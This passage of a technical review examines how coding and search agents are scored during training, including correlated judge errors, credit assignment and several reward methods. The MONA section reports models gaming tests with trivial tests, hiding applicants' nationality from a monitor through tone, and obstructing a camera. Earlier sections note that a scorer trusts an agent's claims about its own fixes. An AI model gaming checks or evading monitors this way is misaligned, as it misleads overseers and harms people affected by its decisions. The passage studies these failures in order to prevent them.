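The learned scorer made finer distinctions but relied partly on the agent's account of its own work. Its success rate fell to 41.4% when Jain and colleagues removed the agent's thoughts from its input, and to 37.6% when they gave it only the final patch. In one failed attempt, the scorer's attention was highest on the agent's claims that the fix worked and covered the edge cases. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines a verdict, but the drop in the success rate also suggests that the scorer relied on the agent's account.

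The combined scorer keeps the n patches with the highest learned scores and ranks them by

number of generated tests passed + learned score.

The learned score lies between 0 and 1, so it only breaks ties among these patches. In an invented example with n = 3, all four patches do equally well on the existing tests.

| Patch | Learned score | Tests passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General repair | 0.8 | 7 | 7.8 |
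| Special case for the jacket order | 0.7 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Even split of the coupon | 0.6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| Edit to an unrelated file | 0.1 | 8 | Excluded |

Toxic tests would have selected the unrelated edit, but the learned scorer excludes it and breaks the tie between the first two patches.

This combination solved 51.0% of the problems, closing about a third of the gap between the tests alone and a perfect choice. Without the exclusion step, it solved 49.8%. With only the project's existing tests and no generated ones, it solved 47.4%, so more than half of the gain over the learned scorer came from the existing tests. Those probably overlap with the tests used to judge whether a patch succeeded, since a successful patch must not break anything that worked before. The generated tests still added 3.6 points.

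SWE-RM alone later reached a much higher success rate with a stronger agent, so the plateau at 43% isn't a general limit on learned scorers. Jain and colleagues didn't report how often the tests and the learned scorer accepted the same wrong patch. Their result shows that each scorer added something to the other, but not that the two scorers' errors were independent.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

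Combining verdicts with Bayes' rule requires each scorer's error rates, which normally take many labelled examples to measure. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared June 2025) describes Weaver, a system that estimates these rates mostly from how often the scorers agree. Weaver uses *weak supervision*, a family of methods for combining unreliable labels.

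Weaver converts every score to accept or reject and drops scorers of low quality. It then assumes that the remaining scorers err independently once the correctness of the answer is fixed. Under this assumption, two scorers agree more often than chance only because both respond to correctness. If π is the share of right answers and d is the difference between the rates at which a scorer accepts right and wrong answers, then for scorers i and j

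P(both accept) − P(i accepts) × P(j accepts) = π(1 − π) × d_i × d_j.

The left side of the equation can be computed from the scores, and Weaver estimates π from labels for about 1% of the questions. Three scorers give three such equations, one for each pair, which is enough to solve for three values of d. Weaver fits all the pairs at once, then uses Bayes' rule to weight each verdict. With the error rates in the opening example, an edit has a 56% chance of being right if the tests accept it and the judge rejects it, and a 25% chance if the tests reject it and the judge accepts it.

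The method can give very wrong results if the scorers make the same mistakes. Suppose we add a reward model to the tests and the judge. It accepts 70% of right edits and 40% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent of theirs. The table shows the equations' results for d, in percentage points.

| Scorer | True d | Estimate if all errors are independent | Estimate if the judge accepts every wrong edit that the tests accept |
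|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 70 | 70 | 94 |
| Judge | 50 | 50 | 67 |
| Reward model | 30 | 30 | 22 |

The tests and the judge agree more often because they share some mistakes, but the equations count this extra agreement as evidence of accuracy. The resulting accuracy estimates are too high for the tests and the judge, and too low for the reward model, which doesn't share their mistakes.

Adding more scorers to Weaver brought diminishing gains, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions. They tested Weaver with 33 reward models and judges, which scored 100 answers from Llama 3.3 70B to each question. Averaged over four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, Weaver selected a right answer 87.7% of the time. The most common answer was right 72.2% of the time, and perfect selection would have reached 91.9%. A plain average of ten highly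 ranked reward models reached 69.1%, barely above the 68.4% from taking the first answer.

A later analysis suggests that the success may not carry over easily. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used Weaver's published scores to pick the highest-scoring answer from groups of 4 to 64. The chosen answer was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH500, but only about 43% of the time on GPQA, below the 46% to 49% for a single judge. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used 100 answers per question and a different selection of questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Weaver's scorers were also all language models, and none of the tests involved an agent's actions.

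### Nine judges, two effective votes

If judges made independent mistakes, a large panel would almost never be wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether mistakes are independent, using nine model judges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

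Kohli measures the panel's *effective votes*, the number of independent judges whose average would be as reliable:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If φ is 0, nine judges count as nine. If it is 1, they count as one. The measured correlation was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

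The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where the judges' errors were independent, the vote was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas judges with independent errors would have been wrong on almost none.

Ambiguous sentences could explain part of this, because several models might share a reasonable reading that most people rejected. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers where the correct choice is fixed in advance. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation.

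The number of effective votes differs somewhat for other panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports 3.51 for ten openly available judges on RewardBench. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found about two effective votes for a panel of 32. They also calculated how many randomly drawn human labels would match the panel's variety of errors, and got between 4.2 and 6.5. The count depends on the definition, but by every measure it was far below the number of judges.

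Li and colleagues improved small panels of judges by replacing at most two members. The models they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the strong models had largely duplicated one another. Choosing judges only by their individual accuracy can therefore produce a weaker panel.

Iyengar's analysis of Weaver's data shows the same problem in mathematics. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH500 questions got approval from at least six of eight judges. The judges accepted 50.7% of wrong answers on average. Eight independent judges with that error rate would have given at least six approvals to about 15% of the wrong answers, so shared mistakes roughly doubled the share.

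The same judges can share many mistakes on one kind of task and far fewer on another. Iyengar also compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such verdicts. A majority helps only if it increases the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones. On MATH500, acceptance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the ratio fell and the extra verdicts did not help. On GPQA, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and selection among 64 answers improved by 4.8 points.

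### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically what averaging can and can't remove. In the simplest version, they divide judge j's error on an answer into two parts:

error_j = c + u_j.

The part c is the same for every judge, and u_j belongs to judge j alone. The average of J judges has an error with variance

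Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

If the error shared by all judges and each judge's independent error both have a variance of 0.5, one judge's total error has a variance of 1. Averaging four judges reduces it to 0.625, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 0.505, because averaging shrinks the independent errors but not the shared one.

Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the common error c either, because the expected disagreement, Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, doesn't depend on c. Suppose five judges rely on an old help page that says the shop splits coupons evenly, and they all give the patch that refunds $94 a score of 0.8. If the patch's true quality is 0.3, the judges share an error of 0.5, but their scores are the same as they would be for a patch that deserves 0.8.

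Two scorers may agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases without further assumptions. Weaver assumes that the scorers' errors are independent, which is the point in doubt. WAS-PO removes correlation between rewards, but it can't distinguish the two cases either.

A developer needs outside evidence, such as an exact calculation of a refund, to check whether scorers make the same mistakes. But if that evidence is sometimes wrong, scorers can appear to share mistakes they didn't make. Suppose a narrow test rejects a correct repair because it uses an unexpected function name, and five judges accept the repair. A study that treats the test as the truth would count the judges' five correct verdicts as identical mistakes.

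Afrin and Shihab propose comparing the judges with two references whose errors are unrelated. The developer calculates the judges' errors against each reference, then the covariance between the two sets of errors. Mistakes in only one reference cancel on average, while errors the judges share remain. Afrin and Shihab recommend references that work differently, such as an exact program check and a separate judge, because two similar language models may share errors.

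In a small experiment, five scorers chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points, and no weighting rule was clearly better than a plain average. The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the experiment had little power to detect differences between the rules.

### Mixing models or mixing kinds of scorer

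Developers often choose judges from different companies, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kohli's results suggest that this helps only a little. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of judges from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

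The evidence from agent tasks is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to treat optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps.

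A low overlap doesn't by itself show that the judges' errors are independent, though. Suppose the figure is the number of errors two judges share, divided by the number that either makes. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, independent errors would overlap by 11%, and an overlap of 20.6% means a correlation of about 0.18. That is still much lower than the 0.39 Kohli measured, so judges' errors on agent tasks may be less correlated than his results suggest.

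There is more reason to expect different mistakes from different kinds of scorer, because they can use different evidence. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) examined a judge that read patches without running them. It made mistakes when it assumed how a function behaved without tracing it, or guessed what an outside library did from a function's name. A test can avoid these mistakes by running the code. Conversely, Mohammadi's judge caught every run that skipped the returns policy, while the program rules caught none.

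*LMR-BENCH* (2025) compared unit tests, a judge and people on code that agents had written to reproduce research. In nearly all disagreements between people and the judge, the judge rejected code that people accepted. The judge tended to look for similarity to the reference solution, whereas a unit test can accept any implementation that behaves correctly. *LMR-BENCH* recommends using both unit tests and a judge.

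*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), which examines agents that grade their own work, gives the most direct comparison between using a panel of judges and using a verifier that retrieves outside information. The errors of the two strongest outside judges had a correlation of 0.69. A panel didn't help, because its errors remained correlated with the bias in the agent's own grades. The verifier tracked the truth far better, and its errors were only weakly correlated with that bias. Agents also tend to favor their own work when they grade it, a bias that a different kind of scorer is less likely to share.

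Different kinds of scorers can still make the same mistake. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that model-written tests focus on the errors that models typically make and miss many bugs in code written by people. If the same model writes a test and judges the patch, its misreading of the returns rule can affect both verdicts. Two scorers can also share a faulty source. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a retrieved statement can introduce a false assumption, which can persist in memory and be reused by another agent. A judge that relies on the same statement may repeat the mistake.

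Wang and colleagues also used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the trajectory contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. This suggests that a second scorer may help most when it has to check evidence the agent ignored, even if the scorer and the agent use similar models.

On present evidence, combining different kinds of scorer probably reduces the correlation between their errors more than combining models of one kind, provided that the scorers use different information and their standards for a correct result come from different sources. A hand-written test and a model judge are likely to meet these conditions, but a judge and a test written by the same model may not.

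### What to measure on agents' actions

Most studies of coding agents can't test whether the scorers make the same mistakes, because they use a project's tests to decide which patches are correct. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, for example, Li (2026) compared three judges with test results on SWE-bench patches. Among patches that failed the tests, those from more capable agents were more likely to be approved by a judge. Iyengar found a similar pattern with basic programming tests: 1.5% of the wrong programs by the small model Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o.

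Stronger agents may make mistakes that look more plausible, so that tests and judges both miss them. Tests may also wrongly reject more patches from stronger agents, which would make the judges in Li's study look less accurate than they are. Only labels that don't depend on the tests or the judges can distinguish between these explanations.

A study could settle whether the scorers make the same mistakes by collecting several thousand code edits from agents of different strengths. Experienced developers would decide which edits are correct without seeing any scorer's verdict, and would resolve disagreements with new tests. The study would then score each edit with the project's tests, model-written tests, two learned reward models, model judges from several companies and the agent itself.

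The researchers should calculate error correlations separately for right and wrong edits. In the opening example, where the judge accepts every wrong edit that the tests accept, the correlation is 0.76 among wrong edits but 0.47 when right and wrong edits are pooled. They should also compare edits to the same task, since two scorers' errors may be correlated merely because some tasks are hard for both. If the correlations between a test and a judge were consistently lower than those between two judges of similar accuracy, combining different kinds of scorer would be the better strategy.

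*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that averages don't show where an extra check makes a difference, and this can be true of an average correlation too. If five judges vote 5–0, one more vote can't change the majority, but if they vote 3–2, it could affect the outcome. The study should therefore also report how often each added scorer corrects a wrong decision and how often it overturns a right one.

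For a developer who already uses tests, the most useful figure is how often a judge also accepts the wrong edits that the tests accept. If the tests accept 20% of wrong edits, a sample of 500 wrong edits will contain about 100 such cases. Suppose the judge accepts 60 of them. The 95% confidence interval is about 50% to 70%, which is well above the 30% expected with independent errors but below the 80% at which the judge's approval would provide no evidence that an edit is right. The judge would then be worth adding, though an edit approved by both would be 86% likely to be right, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

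## Scoring each action or scoring the result

Even a perfect check of the final result doesn't show which actions produced it. Suppose the agent repairs the refund function in its twelfth action, then loses the repair in its twenty-eighth by restoring an old copy of the file. The tests fail, and since GRPO gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, training discourages the correct edit as strongly as the action that undid it. *Credit assignment* is the task of working out how much each action contributed to the result.

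Longer attempts make the problem worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment and related methods, cites an experiment in which coding agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If only the result is scored, the policy gets one number for all of those turns.

Scoring each action would give more detail, but few actions have a program check of their own. A test can confirm that the refund function returns 90, but not that opening the discounts file was a good idea. The value of opening it also depends on whether the agent then uses the coupon records.

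Even a full log of the attempt may not show whether an action helped. Zhang proves that two situations can produce identical logs even though the same action helps in one and harms in the other. Suppose the test server sometimes jams, but the log doesn't record when. The agent restarts the server whenever it jams, and only then, and every attempt succeeds. The log would look the same if restarts fixed jammed servers, or if they had no effect on jammed servers and would have broken working ones.

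### Why adding up action scores goes wrong

Suppose a developer gives the agent a reward of 1 for a successful repair and adds 0.1 for each action that a judge approves. An agent that repairs the function in five approved actions earns 1.5. An agent that takes 20 approved but useless actions, such as carefully rereading files, earns 2.0 without repairing anything. If these are the only two attempts in a group, GRPO gives the useless attempt an advantage of +1 and the successful repair −1. With a bonus of 0.01, an agent could still outscore the repair by taking more useless actions.

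The Universal Verifier avoids this by reporting its process and outcome marks separately, but training needs a single reward. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to reward progress without making useless actions profitable. Their method, *potential-based shaping*, uses a function Φ, the *potential*, that estimates how promising a state is. An action that leads from one state to the next earns an extra reward of

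F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(state),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that determines how much later rewards count. Here is an invented attempt with γ = 1.

| Action | Φ before | Φ after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the refund function | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Reads it again | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Breaks another function | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Undoes the damage | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Corrects the coupon rule | 0.4 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
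| Submits the repair | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |

Rereading earns nothing, and breaking something in order to fix it earns nothing overall. The sum *telescopes*, meaning that the potential of each intermediate state appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. With discounting, two actions earn

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀),

and an attempt with T actions earns γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

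If the potential is 0 at the end of every attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total, −Φ(s₀), for all attempts from the same starting point, so they can't change which policy is best. This guarantee also requires that Φ depend only on the state, that training use the same γ for the shaping and the other rewards, and that F not be altered before it is added to the total. If Φ differs between final states, the shaping acts as a second score for the result.

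If a developer using GRPO sums each attempt's rewards, shaping adds the same total to every attempt in the group, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Shaping can therefore help only if the training algorithm gives different actions different advantages.

Current systems often break the conditions. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list what a task requires and which requirements depend on others. A language model reads each finished attempt and marks which actions met, broke or repaired a requirement, and a formula turns these marks into a potential. Meeting a requirement a second time earns nothing. During training, they also limit the reward for each action, usually to between −0.3 and +0.3, and they don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

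The limit can reopen the loophole. Suppose one careless action destroys 0.6 of potential, and two later actions restore 0.3 each. Without the limit, the agent's total score for this loop is −0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0. The limit reduces the penalty to −0.3, so the total becomes −0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.3, which the agent could collect again by repeating the loop.

### Letting the result decide the sign

Principle Process Reward, or PPR, uses the final result to control the action scores. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A judge with 8 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 2,000 marked trajectories, gives each search step a mark between 0 and 1 for things like whether the query is suitable. A program check compares the final answer with the reference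 and returns 1 or 0. The reward for a step is

step reward = judge's mark + result − 1.

A step with a mark of 0.9 earns +0.9 if the final answer is right and −0.1 if it is wrong. A step with a mark of 0.2 earns +0.2 or −0.8. No step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, and 20 useless steps with marks of 0.9 would earn −2 in total.

The formula still rewards an agent for padding a successful attempt. If the agent would get the answer right anyway, each extra step marked 0.9 adds 0.9 to its total. Xu and colleagues limited attempts to two or three turns, which left little room for padding. A developer with longer tasks would need another safeguard, such as averaging the marks.

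The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter model did on three sets of general questions after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final result only (Search-R1) | 42.9% |
| Result plus unadjusted marks at each step | 38.4% |
| Result plus marks rescaled over the attempt | 43.6% |
| Result plus the sum of the marks, given at the end | 44.6% |
| PPR | 49.1% |

The agent did worse with unadjusted action scores than with none. Across all seven question sets, PPR averaged 37.5%, compared with 32.7% for the best method that rewarded only results. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the lead was smaller, at 40.0% to 38.1%. When Xu and colleagues used other models to score this larger agent's actions, it reached at most 34.9%, so action scores from an unsuitable judge were worse than rewarding only results.

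PPR's judge was not very accurate, classifying 61.3% of about 2,000 test examples correctly. Always answering "bad" would have scored about 51.5%. Such a weak judge could still help, perhaps because the formula repeats the reliable verdict on the result at every step. Giving every step a mark of 0.5 would have shown how much of the gain came from this repetition, but Xu and colleagues didn't report that test.

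### Crediting a tool call by what it adds

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, scores actions without a judge. The researchers also trained search agents on questions with known answers, but allowed up to 60 tool calls per attempt. After each call, a frozen copy of the untrained model calculates the probability of the correct answer given the transcript so far. If the call turned up useful evidence, that probability rises.

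The method measures the remaining gap, d, as the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant. The immediate credit for a call is

credit = ln(d before / d after).

The agent earns 0.69 for halving the gap, whether it starts far from the answer or close to it. These credits also telescope, so their total depends only on the starting and final gaps.

However, a search may return only links, and the evidence appears later, when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore replaces the immediate credit with a weighted average of the credits for the current call and the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The table shows an invented example in which an agent tries to find out which factory made a jacket.

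| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Immediate credit | Averaged credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order record | 4 | 2 | +0.69 | +0.65 |
| Repeats an earlier search | 2 | 2 | 0 | +0.27 |
| Opens the supplier's invoice | 2 | 0.5 | +1.39 | +0.46 |
| Opens a misleading page | 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

Averaging gives the repeated search credit for the invoice that the agent happened to open next. A search that really led to the invoice would get credit in the same way, because the formula doesn't account for whether one action caused the next. The intermediate terms also no longer cancel when the averaged credits are added up.

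TRACE checks the final answer to keep training tied to success. Each tool call gets the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.2 times its own credit, and calls near the end also get a share of the final verdict. If every attempt in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is zero, but the tool calls still get credit. TRACE doesn't divide this credit by the group's standard deviation.

The table shows accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions over a fixed collection of documents, and the average over four benchmarks. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, also uses only the final check.

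| Training method | BrowseComp-Plus, 4 billion parameters | Average | BrowseComp-Plus, 30 billion parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 13.4% | 8.4% | 16.7% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 29.5% | 36.4% | 32.5% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 28.2% | 39.7% | 33.3% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 34.0% | 42.6% | 38.1% |

TRACE led on every benchmark in this comparison. Looking too far ahead reduced the smaller model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 28.9%, lower than with plain GRPO. Giving too much weight to tool-call credit also lowered accuracy. Tao and colleagues ran each ablation only once and warn that small differences are only suggestive.

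The method suits questions with one short answer. A developer can write a correct refund function in many ways, so the probability of one reference version would be a poor measure of progress towards a different correct one.

Another approach lets the agent pick out its own important actions. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes summaries of its work that cite earlier turns. An agent could abuse this by citing everything, so the method compares citations across attempts at the same question. Turns cited only in successful attempts get extra credit, and turns cited in several failed attempts but no successful ones get a larger penalty. On BrowseComp-Plus, the method beat the strongest alternative by 8.5 points with one model and 5.6 with a larger one. The test had only 83 questions, so 8.5 points is about seven questions.

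### Scoring actions without a known answer

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, or SIOP, removes the need for a known answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, have the agent attempt each question several times, then group the final answers by meaning. A group gets more weight if more attempts reached that answer and if the pages they retrieved support it:

weight ∝ share of attempts × e^(η × support),

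where η sets the influence of the evidence. The credit for an action is

credit = weight × [ln P(answer after the action) − ln P(answer before it)],

where the answer is the one that the same attempt eventually gave.

Suppose five of eight attempts end with factory A and three end with factory B. Without the evidence term, the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. An action that doubles the probability of its attempt's answer scores 0.43 in an attempt that ends with A and 0.26 in one that ends with B. If the support scores from the retrieved pages are 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A, and η is 1, B's weight rises to 0.57, above A's.

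This correction fails if the pages are misleading too. An action that makes the agent more confident in a popular wrong answer then earns high credit. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer can become the majority when the model has a consistent bias or retrieval returns misleading evidence. The system also relies on a separate, outside language model to decide which answers mean the same thing and whether a page supports them.

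SIOP's credits telescope, but the guarantee of potential-based shaping doesn't apply to them. The potential depends on the answer the agent will give later, so two attempts in the same state can have different potentials. The potential also doesn't return to zero at the end of an attempt.

The table gives the average share of exactly correct answers on seven sets of search questions.

| What the reward uses | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
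|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common answer (TTRL) | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| Share of attempts with the same answer (EMPO) | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| SIOP | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Known answers, result only (GRPO) | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| Known answers, credit for each turn (IGPO) | 36.9% | 40.1% |

SIOP gained about one point over the other methods that lacked known answers. When Hu and colleagues kept its action rewards but summed them and gave every token the same advantage, the smaller model's score fell from 36.0% to 35.1%, so part of the gain seems to come from crediting particular actions.

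The last two rows bear more directly on the dispute because both methods had access to the correct answers. Crediting each turn made almost no difference to the smaller model and added 1.3 points for the larger one. TRACE's gains were several times as large, on questions that take many more searches. This is consistent with action scores mattering more in longer attempts, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

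### Approving actions without looking at the results

PPR, TRACE and SIOP all reward earlier actions based on what happens later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose rewarding each action without using later results. They worry that an agent can use an early action to make a later score easier to get. For example, a coding agent could write weak tests first and then submit bad code that passes them. Each step may look acceptable to the overseer (the person or model supplying the reward) even though the plan as a whole is cheating.

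In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

reward now + expected later rewards.

With MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it learns to maximise

reward now + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. The overseer can think far ahead, but must not wait to see what the action leads to. If an action prepares a cheat that the overseer doesn't recognise as useful, it earns no approval, and the success of the cheat later doesn't reward it either. The agent also has no reason to prolong its work to collect future approvals, so the 20 approved actions lose their combined appeal.

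Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three simple environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code for it. A model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered, and the code's score depended on passing them. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all expected the same output. Its code then earned high rewards but did badly on separate, well-made tests. With MONA and the same scorers, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

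In the second environment, the model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approve or refuse the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. Changing only the nationality changed the model's decisions, although the monitor almost never raised an alarm. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.

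The third was a grid where an agent earned a point for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead obstructed the camera's view with one block, then pushed both blocks into the hole. An agent trained with MONA scored only once, as intended.

Another test with the loans shows how strict the separation has to be. A frozen model made the loan decision from each summary, and that decision was used as the approval. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, this time to the frozen model. By this standard, TRACE's credit isn't safe approval either, because it depends on what each tool call returned and partly on later calls.

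The protection reduces performance, because an agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan whose value the overseer doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players and turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty finding it. In the grid, an agent trained with noisy approval needed to plan further ahead to solve the task reliably, which also brought it closer to discovering the camera trick.

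MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single action, such as submitting code that lists the expected output for each test. The developer therefore has to choose steps small enough to evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Their language-model experiments had only two steps, so they don't show how much performance a coding agent that takes 60 steps would lose with MONA.

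### How well judges mark single steps

Both PPR and MONA need someone or something to score individual actions. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence here of how well current models do this. It collected 67,264 human labels on the steps of agents operating desktop computers. It divided 305 tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and people marked which subgoal each step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

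The researchers then gave whole trajectories to three OpenAI models. The table shows the largest and smallest models, each at its highest reasoning effort. The scores are macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, so a judge can't do well by always giving the more common label.

| Question about the step | Person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
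| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| Judging cost per trajectory | Not given | 82 cents | 5 cents |

The judges could tell when an agent had completed a subgoal but were much worse at recognising progress towards one. The progress figures may overstate their ability, since they include only verdicts where the judge had got the subgoal and its feasibility right. More reasoning made Sol less likely to call a subgoal infeasible. It did so in 9.7% of cases with no reasoning and 5.1% with the most, while people did so in 15.3%.

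Wang and colleagues suggest that whether an edit counts as progress is partly a matter of opinion. If an edit adds a needed function but also introduces a bug, one evaluator might reasonably count it as progress and another might not. But people working independently agreed with each other far more often than the model judges agreed with them, so ambiguity explains only part of the judges' disagreement with people.

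These results favour rewarding completed subgoals over marking every step for progress. A developer could set the potential to the share of subgoals completed. With nine subgoals, completing one would add about 0.11 to the reward, repeating it would add nothing, and undoing it would subtract about 0.11. This reward is less detailed, but it relies on a question the judges answered almost as well as people did.

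The results are less informative about MONA, because the judges in *OSWorld-Pro* saw the whole trajectory, including what happened after each step, whereas MONA's overseer must judge a step without knowing what will follow. Predicting whether a step will be useful is probably harder than recognising in hindsight that it was.

### A comparison at equal cost

Scoring each action costs money that a developer could spend on more attempts. Tao and colleagues gave TRACE and GRPO the same number of attempts per question, but TRACE also had to run the frozen model over each transcript. Zhang says that studies of credit assignment should report equal budgets, among other things.

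Suppose it costs 80 cents to generate an attempt and run the final tests, and another 80 cents for a judge to score its actions. For the price of eight attempts with action scores, the developer could have 16 with tests alone. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, at least one attempt succeeds in 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of 16, so buying more attempts would provide a signal in many groups that would otherwise have none. If the policy succeeds only 0.5% of the time, the figures are 4% and 8%. Most groups fail completely either way, so action scores have more to offer on such tasks.

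A fair experiment would start with one coding agent and tasks that take about 5, 20 or 80 actions, with easy and hard tasks at each length. It would train copies of the agent on the same total budget, including the cost of scoring, with these rewards:

- the final tests alone, with all the remaining money spent on more attempts
- the final tests and a judge's marks, combined as in PPR
- the final tests and a potential based on completed subgoals
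- MONA's approval, with no reward from later results
- the final tests and the judge's marks, shuffled among the actions of each attempt.

If shuffled marks worked as well as real ones, the benefit would not come from crediting the right actions. Experienced developers should judge the finished repairs with tests not used in training. Some tasks should also let an agent cheat in two steps, because measuring only success would show how much MONA reduces it but not whether MONA prevents such cheating.

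The researchers could check the action scores directly on a small sample. They would save the complete state before an action, including the files and databases, then continue many times from that action and many times from an alternative. Zhang shows that the difference in success rates is an unbiased estimate of what the action contributed, provided everything else about the continuations is the same. With 200 continuations of each, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points when success rates are near 50%. Checking 100 actions this way would take 40,000 continuations, which is far too many for routine training but feasible for testing scorers that need less computation.

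If the agent trained on tests alone did as well as the one also trained on action scores at every task length and difficulty, action scores would not be worth adding. If it did worse only on tasks it almost never solved, a developer could use action scores early in training and drop them once the agent completed tasks often enough to learn from its successes.

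## What training does to a combined score

Developers test a combined score on attempts an agent has already made. Training then makes the agent do more of whatever scored well, including any wrong work the scorers accepted. Researchers disagree about whether a score that is accurate on those first attempts will stay accurate after many training updates. Some report that training still works when the score contains a good deal of error, while others have seen the score rise as the work got worse. Much of the disagreement comes from studying different kinds of error, since an agent can learn to cause some scoring errors but not others.

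### Errors that mostly slow learning

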